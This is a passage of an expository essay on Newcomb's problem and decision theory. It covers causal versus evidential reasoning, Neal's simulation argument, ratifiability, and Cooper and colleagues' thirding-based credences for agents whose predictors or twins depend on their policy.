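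In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category where 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category where 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Both rates become 77% if it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one.

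A participant who knows her own category and how the predictor treats it already knows how likely the million is to be there, so her choice gives her no further evidence. If she doesn't know her category, her choice is evidence about it, and therefore about the money. EDT then recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both because she is certainly not a simulation and cannot affect the forecast.

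Neal thinks CDT is right here, and the example supports this. One-boxers average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000, but the gap comes entirely from the proportion of each group in each category. Whatever they choose, everyone in the smaller category and 13.9% of the larger category find the million. Within each category, two-boxers therefore average $1,000 more than one-boxers.

To persuade readers who still prefer one box, Neal starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. In the usual version, the lesion causes a desire to smoke, which the smoker can notice before deciding. Neal changes this so that everyone wants to smoke, and the lesion instead makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends it. People then can't tell from their desire whether they have the lesion before they decide, and EDT seems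 to recommend abstaining. It also seems to recommend paying to find out whether one has the lesion, and then smoking either way. Neal considers this plainly irrational.

### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal next considers a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. It puts the million in every participant's opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and in nobody's box otherwise. Participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, for some R above 1/2, but they don't know which.

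Suppose R is 0.8 and a participant initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, taking one box should make her 80% confident that most people do the same and that the million is there. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because one person's choice doesn't affect a forecast about the whole population.

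In this case, either everyone in a population finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but that is not a good objection here. The two-boxers do better even though each of them expects to be poor and each one-boxer expects to be rich.

Neal sees the prisoner's dilemma and voting in large elections as problems of this kind. In one example, a tolerant and conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate. Tolerance inclines people towards the liberal, and conscientiousness inclines them towards the conservative. If she votes, she learns that conscientious people are probably voting in large numbers, which is bad news for her side. Under EDT, staying at home could therefore be the better choice even if voting were no burden to her. This is awkward for people who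 use EDT to explain why voting is worthwhile.

A defender of EDT can accept that the causal facts are the same in all these cases but deny that they determine what to do. Still, Neal's sequence makes it harder to defend one-boxing against the category predictor while smoking in the lesion case.

### Several unreliable simulations

According to Neal, predicting almost everyone's choice with around 99.99% accuracy requires simulation, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. If one simulation is not reliable enough, the predictor might run several.

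Suppose it runs three and follows the majority. An agent deliberating about the boxes is then a simulation with probability 3/4. If it expects every instance, real and simulated, to take one box with probability p, the CDT advantage of one-boxing is

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000.

The factor 2p(1 − p) is the chance that the other two simulations disagree, which is the only case where a simulated choice matters. If every instance is certain to take one box, no single simulation can change the majority, so the agent might as well take both in case it is real. The agent is indifferent between the two choices at p ≈ 0.99983. Planning to take one box with this probability is also the best plan, with an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal's point is that randomising can help at all, which it could not do if the real and simulated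 agents were a single person who necessarily made the same choice.

The formula also makes always taking both boxes ratifiable, although doing so is worth only $1,000. If the agent expects every instance to take both boxes, one-boxing again has no chance of changing the majority and is worth $250 less than two-boxing. An absentminded driver can get stuck in the same failure to coordinate. The result is fragile, because the agent will prefer one box if it gives every instance more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one-boxing. But a CDT agent needs some reason to assign that chance, which it didn't need when there was one simulation.

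### Betting on the forecast

Neal's last case is Newcomb insurance, a variant by Arif Ahmed. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

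| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the agent chooses a whole plan in advance, CDT rules out both plans that bet "right". Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". But once the agent has taken its boxes, CDT recommends betting "right" if the predictor is more than 75% accurate. An agent that chooses step by step therefore ends up with a plan it would have rejected at the start. Ahmed uses this against two-boxers who tell one-boxers that they could have done better.

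Neal replies that no category predictor could create this problem. An agent that has narrowed its options to the two plans that bet "wrong" keeps changing its mind, like the man in Damascus. Neal imagines giving the agent a button that switches its tentative choice and a timer that makes the choice final at an unknown moment. The agent keeps pressing the button, so its final choice is effectively random. At the point of indifference, each forecast has probability 1/2, so a predictor that can't foresee the moment-to-moment switching is right only half the time.

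This reply doesn't cover an agent that foresees how it will bet and picks its boxes accordingly. On Ahmed's analysis, such an agent settles on whichever choice it first thought the predictor had forecast. Neal doubts that the agent's first impression should decide its choice, but it would at least stop the agent from switching between choices.

With a nearly perfect simulation, taking one box and betting "right" is worth almost $125 and is the only ratifiable plan of the four, so CDT agrees with EDT. If the transparent box also contains a small sum, there is a second ratifiable policy, which randomises and has a lower value. Neal rejects it by adding a rule that prefers the ratifiable policy with the higher value. He also questions whether anyone could accurately simulate such an indecisive person, since tiny errors would grow.

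### Cruder ways to predict

Readers of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor needs to foresee only one choice. One suggested that it might have to model only a small part of the brain, and pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson replied that the agent could base its choice on any memory it liked, so the predictor must be able to foresee anything that might influence the choice.

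This reply shows only that some possible agents are hard to predict. The predictor has to predict actual people, and someone who always reasons that the money is already there may be predictable from a short questionnaire. The psychologist in Sobel's version was right about 198 of 200 people, which could happen without any simulation if few of them chose on a whim.

The predictor's accuracy is also limited evidence about its method. Neal's 2006 paper notes that a perfect simulation could lead to many wrong forecasts if a careless assistant filled the boxes. A predictor that is right 75% of the time could therefore be running a simulation, sorting people into categories, or doing both.

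CDT can recommend one box even if the agent only weakly suspects that the predictor runs simulations. If the agent gives probability c to a predictor that runs one simulation, and the rest to a predictor that runs none, the arithmetic is the same as for the predictor that sometimes simulates. Under thirding, CDT then recommends one box if c is above 1/1000, provided the agent has no better evidence about whether it is real.

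### Evidence of being real

Many people would have such evidence. According to Neal, current technology is very far from being able to measure and simulate a brain in enough detail. Someone who knows this and is facing a psychologist with a questionnaire could reasonably put the chance of being a simulation well below 1/1001.

If thought depends on the brain's exact quantum state, nobody can copy a mind perfectly, because no procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). Aaronson replied to a reader in 2005 that the predictor needs only the probabilities of each choice, though he allowed that it might be unable to learn the brain's state. In his 2013 essay, he treats whether minds can be copied as an open question and warns against ruling it out just because it would create philosophical problems. Neal thinks that a conscious simulation is probably possible in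 principle, but that for some people it would often choose differently from the original.

Someone who thinks simulations can't be conscious can also be sure of being real. Neal accepts this and says such a person should treat the simulation like a category predictor and take both boxes.

A conscious but imperfect simulation might notice something odd about its surroundings. It would then take one box, while the real agent, noticing nothing odd, would take both. The forecast would be wrong, so a predictor with a good record against people who look for such clues probably leaves none in its simulations.

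What happens after the choice matters less. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated agent finds when it opens the box. Another suggested that the predictor could end the simulation before then, since it would already have the simulated agent's choice. In that case, an agent that went on to spend the money would know it was real, but only after choosing.

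### What a simulated agent would want

If a simulated agent doesn't care how much money the real agent gets, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. It should then choose as if it were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. This objection is serious because the usual problem assumes that people want money for themselves. Neal's own conditions rule out caring about what other participants receive.

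Aaronson stipulates that the agent, simulated or not, is trying to maximise what the real agent earns. Neal (2006) suggests that the simulated agent might feel sympathy for the real one, or that the agent might already have planned to give the money to charity. The charity version completely avoids the question of why a simulated agent would care what the real one earns, since it doesn't matter who makes the donation.

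Neal (2026) argues that it would be bizarre for a selfish agent who might be a simulation to be indifferent to the real agent, because the real agent has almost the same thoughts and may well be the one making the choice. Neal also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future.

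A selfish agent could object that its future self will continue its present life, while the real agent will not continue the simulation's life. Neal's argument doesn't refute this view of self-interest. But the objection works only if the simulated agent is almost completely indifferent to the real one. If it values each dollar that goes to the real agent at a fraction v of a dollar for itself, then at s = 1/2 the advantage of one-boxing is 500,000v − 500, which is positive for any v above 1/1000.

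### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

In the standard story, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. An agent that may be a simulation does not know this, because the predictor fills the boxes after the simulated choice. A two-boxer can therefore say that the argument changes the problem.

Neal accepts that this may be so, but argues that people's intuitions about a near-perfect predictor don't count against CDT either way. If the uncertainty disqualifies the problem, a proper Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. If it doesn't, CDT recommends taking one box.

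To support two-boxing, Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the boxes and would recommend taking both, whatever they contain. Neal answers that if the agent is a simulation, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking only one box.

One of Aaronson's readers proposed a simpler explanation for the predictor's record, that it cheats by changing the contents after the agent has chosen. CDT would then recommend taking one box simply because the choice affects the money. But this is no longer Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

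Neal's reply doesn't address a large part of the original disagreement. Many people would take one box against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and a predictor might reach that accuracy by sorting people into categories, without simulating them. If these people would still take one box after learning that nobody had simulated them, the chance of being a simulation doesn't explain their choice.

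### One choice with two effects

Spohn's account and functional decision theory also recommend one-boxing on broadly causal grounds, but in them a single decision affects both the act and the forecast. Cooper and colleagues point out that under the simulation argument, the agent can influence either the act or the forecast, but not both. With a perfect predictor, the simulation argument therefore gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500, half its advantage under the other two accounts.

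The simulation argument requires no special variable for the agent's policy and no logical causation, but it does require assumptions about consciousness, self-locating belief and what a simulated agent values. The other accounts don't depend on these assumptions. With three simulations, an agent that sets its policy everywhere at once also cannot get stuck taking both boxes.

This contrast is less clear for artificial agents. Neal notes that a predictor could copy a computer program exactly and run it in an identical artificial environment, but asks whether the two runs would contain two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, it has no reason to wonder which run it is in, and its choice produces the acts in both runs.

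The possibility of being simulated can change CDT's advice in the variant with two transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor simulates an agent that sees the million, and fills the real agent's box only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind. A CDT agent that sees the million and expects to take one box has a credence of 1/2 that it is the simulation. One-boxing is then better by $499,000 in expectation, since a simulated agent that took both boxes would leave the real one with only $1,000. An agent that sees an empty box knows it is real, because the predictor never simulates that situation, so it takes both boxes. Updateless theories recommend the same policy, but the CDT agent reaches it while using everything it observes.

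All of this requires a second place where the agent might be. A predictor that runs no copy of the agent doesn't obviously provide one, although Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reasonably treat the forecast as a place where it could be.

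## Predictors that depend on the agent without copying it

The simulation argument gives a CDT agent a reason to take one box only if the predictor might be running a copy of the agent. Many predictors don't run a copy, and a twin who merely thinks along similar lines isn't a copy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT could still accept the best plan in such cases if the agent had suitable beliefs about where it is.

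Suppose a predictor is right 75% of the time and nobody knows how it works. It fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if the agent takes both. Suppose also that the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to being the prediction, and 1/2 to being the person in front of the boxes. If it is the prediction, choosing one box raises the chance of a full box by 0.5, which is worth $500,000. If it is the person, choosing one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

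0.5 × 500,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $249,500.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that what an agent identifies with should perhaps depend only on how things behave. An agent that expects a forecast to match its act exactly might then treat the forecast as it would treat an exact copy, though it sounds odd to say that an agent might be a prediction. This reasoning is less convincing for a forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time.

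Thirding would give the agent the same credence of 1/2 in being a simulation if the predictor always ran one simulation and reversed the result a quarter of the time. Thirding gives 1/3 for the equally accurate predictor that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses. So the agent can't infer how likely it is to be a simulation from the predictor's accuracy alone.

### Dependence functions

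In Cooper and colleagues' decision problems, anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy is a "dependant". A dependence function gives a dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, the function for the 75% predictor is

F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

An exact copy of the agent has F(p) = p, and so does the agent itself when it stands in front of the boxes.

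As in the theorem about exact copies, a problem moves through a series of states until it ends with a payoff, but here one of the dependants acts in each state. The absentminded driver's problem has one state for each of its two exits, and the same dependant, with F(p) = p, acts in both states.

The best plan is the policy with the highest expected payoff when every dependant follows its function. This is EDT's definition of the best plan, as Cooper and colleagues point out. If the predictor had read the agent's genes at birth, a later commitment to one-boxing would be evidence that the box was full but would not help to fill it, so a causal reasoner planning at that point would still take both boxes. The framework doesn't represent how the dependence arises, so it treats this predictor like one that runs simulations.

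### Twins who are not copies

The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora must decide twice, because she takes a sleeping drug that makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she refuses to testify both times. Dorothea's payoff is 2 if both twins defect. It falls by 2 if she cooperates and rises by 3 if Theodora does.

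If Dorothea cooperates with probability p and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) on each occasion, Dorothea's planning value is

2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

Ordinary CDT recommends defecting, because Dorothea's choice has no effect on Theodora's.

Suppose Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive, with

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

If Dorothea always cooperates or always defects, Theodora still does the opposite one time in six. Theodora would behave exactly this way if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora does this. There would be six simulated choices and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being one of Theodora's simulations.

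A simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening. A simulated Dorothea therefore expects to gain 3 × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) by cooperating, and a real one loses 2. Under CDT, the advantage of cooperating is

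(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and at p ≈ 0.88.

| Probability of cooperating | Ratifiable? | Planning value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy and is ratifiable, so the new beliefs give the result the authors want. But cooperating 36% of the time, the worst policy, is also ratifiable. So is always defecting, since a single simulation can't change the majority when the other two defect. Always cooperating is not ratifiable, for a similar reason. If the other simulations are certain to cooperate, Dorothea's choice matters only if she is real, and then defecting gains her 2.

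### When simulations can reproduce the dependence

An exact model of this kind is not always possible. If a dependant runs N simulations, the probability of any particular sequence of results is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. The dependant responds to each sequence by performing each act with some nonnegative probability, so the total probability of each act is a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the probability of every act can be written in this form, simulations can reproduce the dependence function.

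They give F(p) = 4p(1 − p) as a polynomial that doesn't qualify. The chance of cooperating has the right form, but the chance of defecting, (1 − 2p)², can't be written without a negative coefficient. A twin with this function would always defect if Dorothea always defected, and would be certain to cooperate if Dorothea tossed a fair coin. If the twin worked by running simulations of Dorothea, the twin would have to defect whenever every simulation defected. But if each simulation tossed a fair coin, they would sometimes all defect, however many there were, so the twin could not be certain to cooperate.

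Any polynomial that never gives an act a probability of zero qualifies. This includes the indecisive Theodora, whose chance of cooperating stays between 1/6 and 5/6.

In another version of the dilemma, Dorothea takes a medicine that has a 20% chance of confusing her, in which case she chooses at random. If she would cooperate with probability p when clear-headed, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks that Theodora's chance of cooperating on both occasions is the same, so Theodora's dependence function for each occasion is

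F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

The planning value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so the best plan is to always cooperate, which gives 2.9. A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour.

### Approximate simulations

Simulations can still approximate this dependence. Suppose Theodora runs N simulations at each awakening and puts the share that cooperate into the formula in place of p. If three out of four cooperate, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As N grows, her behaviour approaches the true function uniformly in p. This works for any continuous dependence function, and the best plans for the approximate problems approach those for the original.

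There are now 2N simulated choices on Theodora's side and one choice on Dorothea's. For large N, the advantage of cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1), so CDT recommends always cooperating. But with 100 simulations at each awakening, Dorothea has a credence of only 1/201 that she is Dorothea. The more accurate the model, the lower this credence, and no credences correspond to the limit of infinite N.

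Approximation also makes it too easy for a policy to be ratifiable. An approximate function can stay very close to the true one and still have many tiny ripples, and a policy at the top or bottom of a ripple can be ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues show that with suitable ripples, any policy in a simple problem can be the limit of ratifiable ones. They also show that a best plan is always such a limit, whatever approximations the agent uses.

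A local model avoids both problems. CDT considers changing only one act while the agent's policy stays fixed, so the simulations need to match the dependence function only near the policy the agent expects to follow. Different policies can have different models. A local model exists at a policy exactly when the dependence function is differentiable there, that is, has a well-defined slope.

If Dorothea expects to always cooperate, one simulation at each awakening is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and 0.53 if it defects. Dorothea then has a credence of 2/3 in being a simulation and expects to gain 4/15 by cooperating. The model would be wrong about a Dorothea who always defected, since Theodora would then cooperate with probability 0.32, but this error doesn't affect CDT's advice to a Dorothea who expects to cooperate.

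The agent has to accept that different simulations would be running if its policy were different, even though its policy doesn't cause them to run. A causal decision theorist can accept this because CDT already disregards the same kind of correlation in Newcomb's problem.

### Weighting dependants by how strongly they respond

Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations and work directly with the slope. They call the method generalised generalised thirding (GGT), because it extends a form of thirding that they call "generalised". Each dependant has two features:

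- a weight ρ, which reflects how strongly it responds to the agent's policy;
- a translation τ, which says how the dependant behaves if the agent is in its position and chooses act a.

Suppose the agent has policy π and moves a small probability ε towards act a. The weight and the translation must satisfy

new behaviour ≈ F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(π)).

As the agent's policy moves towards a, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(a) ρ times as fast. For the 75% predictor with a weight of 1, choosing one box translates into filling the opaque box with probability 0.75, and choosing both boxes translates into filling it with probability 0.25. The $249,500 is calculated from these probabilities.

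The agent's credence in being at a state s is

P(s) = ρ × expected visits to s / the sum of the same product over all states,

where ρ is the weight of the dependant that acts in each state. If every dependant is an exact copy with a weight of 1, this is ordinary thirding.

For the medicated Dorothea, the paper uses a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice. Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6, so her credence in being Theodora is 5/6. In Theodora's position, cooperating raises the chance that both of Theodora's choices are cooperative by 0.2. Overall, cooperating gains Dorothea

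3 × 0.2 × 5/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 1/6.

The weight of 0.8 is slightly too small under the paper's rule, because the translation of "defect" would be a negative probability for a Dorothea who always cooperates. With a weight of 1, her credence in being Theodora is 4/5 and the gain is 0.16, so the advice is the same.

The planning value, 2.1 + 0.8p, has a slope of 0.8. In each model, the gain from cooperating is this slope divided by the sum of weights times expected visits, where each simulation counts as one.

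| Model of the medicated Dorothea's problem | Weighted visits | Credence in being herself | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations at each awakening | 201 | 1/201 | about 0.004 |
| One simulation at each awakening | 3 | 1/3 | 4/15 |
| GGT with weights 0.8 and 2 | 4.8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The method works in general because a higher weight makes the agent more confident that it is a dependant but reduces, by the same factor, the difference its choice makes if it is one. This leaves the slope of the planning value divided by a positive number.

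The main theorem extends the slope test for exact copies to CDT with GGT, provided that every dependence function is differentiable. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when the planning value doesn't slope upward towards any single act. Every best plan passes this test, but inferior policies can pass too. For the indecisive Theodora's sister, the same three policies are ratifiable under GGT as in the exact simulation model. The theorem generalizes Piccione and Rubinstein's result about exact copies, which also appears in Jessica Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (UDT is an updateless theory, and SIA is thirding).

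### Cases that no credences can fix

The theorem doesn't cover dependence functions that jump. Suppose someone offers the agent a bottle of wine, and a predictor has poisoned it if and only if the agent had any chance of drinking it. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0. Drinking with probability p is worth −100p, so the best plan is never to drink.

An agent that expects to follow this plan is sure the wine is safe. If it is the person at the table, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the person won't drink anyway. CDT therefore recommends drinking, so the best plan isn't ratifiable.

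Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs about location can avoid this result. They require the agent to give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and to expect its choice there to affect what that copy does. It must also give no credence to situations that never arise under its policy. An agent could avoid the wine if it believed there was more than a 1/101 chance that it was sitting in front of a poisoned bottle, but no such bottle exists under the best policy.

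The example works only if the predictor can distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of one in a trillion. Suppose the predictor instead ran 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them. Its dependence function would then be smooth, and the best plan would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000. That plan would be ratifiable. So this limit matters less for predictors that use a finite sample of the agent's behaviour.

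Correlated randomisation is a more practical problem. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's adversarial offer, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor has simulated the agent once and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take. If the simulation declined, the predictor chose a box at random. When the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, an agent that picks a box at random gets the $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents. Picking at random is then the best plan and the only ratifiable one.

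Suppose instead that the agent and the simulation get the same result from every coin. The agent then always picks the empty box, so the best plan is to decline. But whatever the agent believes about the simulation, at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding the $3. If the agent is real, taking that box gains it at least 50 cents on average. Now suppose it expects everyone to decline. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, so it will want to take a box as long as it gives some credence to being real.

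Dropping the demand for a ratifiable policy doesn't help here. Cooper and colleagues show that, if the agent learns nothing about the other choice from its own existence, CDT never declines, whatever the agent believes it will do. Computer programs may often be in this position, since two runs of the same program can easily use the same random numbers.

### Whether anyone should hold these beliefs

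The obvious objection is that GGT chooses these beliefs to give the desired answer. It also doesn't determine the credences. An agent that faces the 75% predictor and expects to one-box can use any weight ρ of at least 2/3, which gives it a credence of ρ/(1 + ρ) in being the prediction.

| Weight of the prediction | Credence in being the prediction | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 40% | $299,400 |
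| 1 | 50% | $249,500 |
| 2 | 67% | $166,333 |
| 99 | 99% | $4,990 |

All of these weights lead to one-boxing, so the choice among them doesn't affect the decision. It does matter if the credences are supposed to be beliefs. A driver who uses thirding can check his credence against how often drivers visit each exit, and can use it to price a bet. No similar count would show whether an agent is the prediction 40% or 99% of the time.

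Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs aren't unique. Their stated aim is to find "beliefs that *justify* good policies", not just the policies. They also don't let the beliefs depend on the payoffs, so the same weights have to support the best plan whether the opaque box holds $1 million or $10. This is harder than fitting a credence to each answer separately.

But the paper does use the best plan to choose between possible rules. Under a simpler rule, the agent would suppose that, in the predictor's position, the dependence function applies directly to whatever the agent chooses. The paper tests this rule on an adversarial offer with four simulations, where the predictor fills a box only if all four make the same choice. The best plan is to take a box about 4.6% of the time and to favour one of them by roughly four to one. Under the simpler rule, an agent that expects to favour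 box 1 would prefer box 2 in both positions, so the best plan isn't ratifiable. The paper rejects the rule for this reason and because it considers the rule's advice unintuitive.

The beliefs can also conflict with plain evidence. If Dorothea's shoes are red and Theodora's are blue, Dorothea can look down and see which twin she is. On ordinary thirding, she should then be certain that she is Dorothea, so under CDT she would defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to being in places where it would have seen something different. Under their extension to several observations, with weights of 1, an agent that can see $1 million in a transparent box would have a credence of about 1/2 that it is a 99% reliable forecast made before the money was put there. It would leave the other $1,000 behind, as it would under updateless theories.

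Neal, who accepts one-boxing only against a predictor that simulates the agent, discusses a prisoner's dilemma between people who are merely similar. Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged for $1 million to go to the other. Each can secretly replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Alice knows only that Sue comes from the same population as she does.

Alice's own choice is slight evidence about how such people behave. Suppose she knows as much about them as if she had watched 500 of them, half of whom cooperated. Her estimate of the chance that Sue will cooperate is then about 0.2 percentage points higher if Alice cooperates than if she defects. With $1 million at stake, this difference is worth about $2,000, more than the $1,000 she gives up, so EDT recommends cooperating. If Sue's behaviour depends on Alice's policy to the same degree, CDT with GGT also recommends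 cooperating, and for this Alice needs a credence of only about 0.4% that she is Sue.

Neal thinks Alice should defect. He argues that Sue's choice is not a prediction about Alice in particular, because it would be an equally good guide to any other embezzler of the same type. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Alice might be Sue. A defender of GGT can reply that Alice's credence that she is Sue is low because the resemblance is weak, but this assumes that the credence should be based on resemblance.

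Cheryl's bananas raise a similar difficulty. Suppose she regards a policy of eating bananas as evidence that she has a potassium deficiency. Her potassium level then varies with her policy in the only sense the framework requires, so it could count as a dependant. If it had a weight of 1, she would have a credence of 1/2 in being her own potassium level, and CDT would advise her to skip the banana, which is the advice it was supposed to avoid. The margin would be about 4.8 units, half the margin under EDT.

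The framework therefore needs a rule for what counts as a dependant. The rule could admit only things that model the agent's reasoning, which would exclude potassium. But some predictors are hard to classify. In one of Neal's examples, people of Norwegian and Italian descent share a town, and a predictor is right about 80% of them, perhaps by using church membership lists or bowling scores. GGT recommends taking one box if the forecast counts as a dependant; otherwise CDT recommends taking both, as Neal does.
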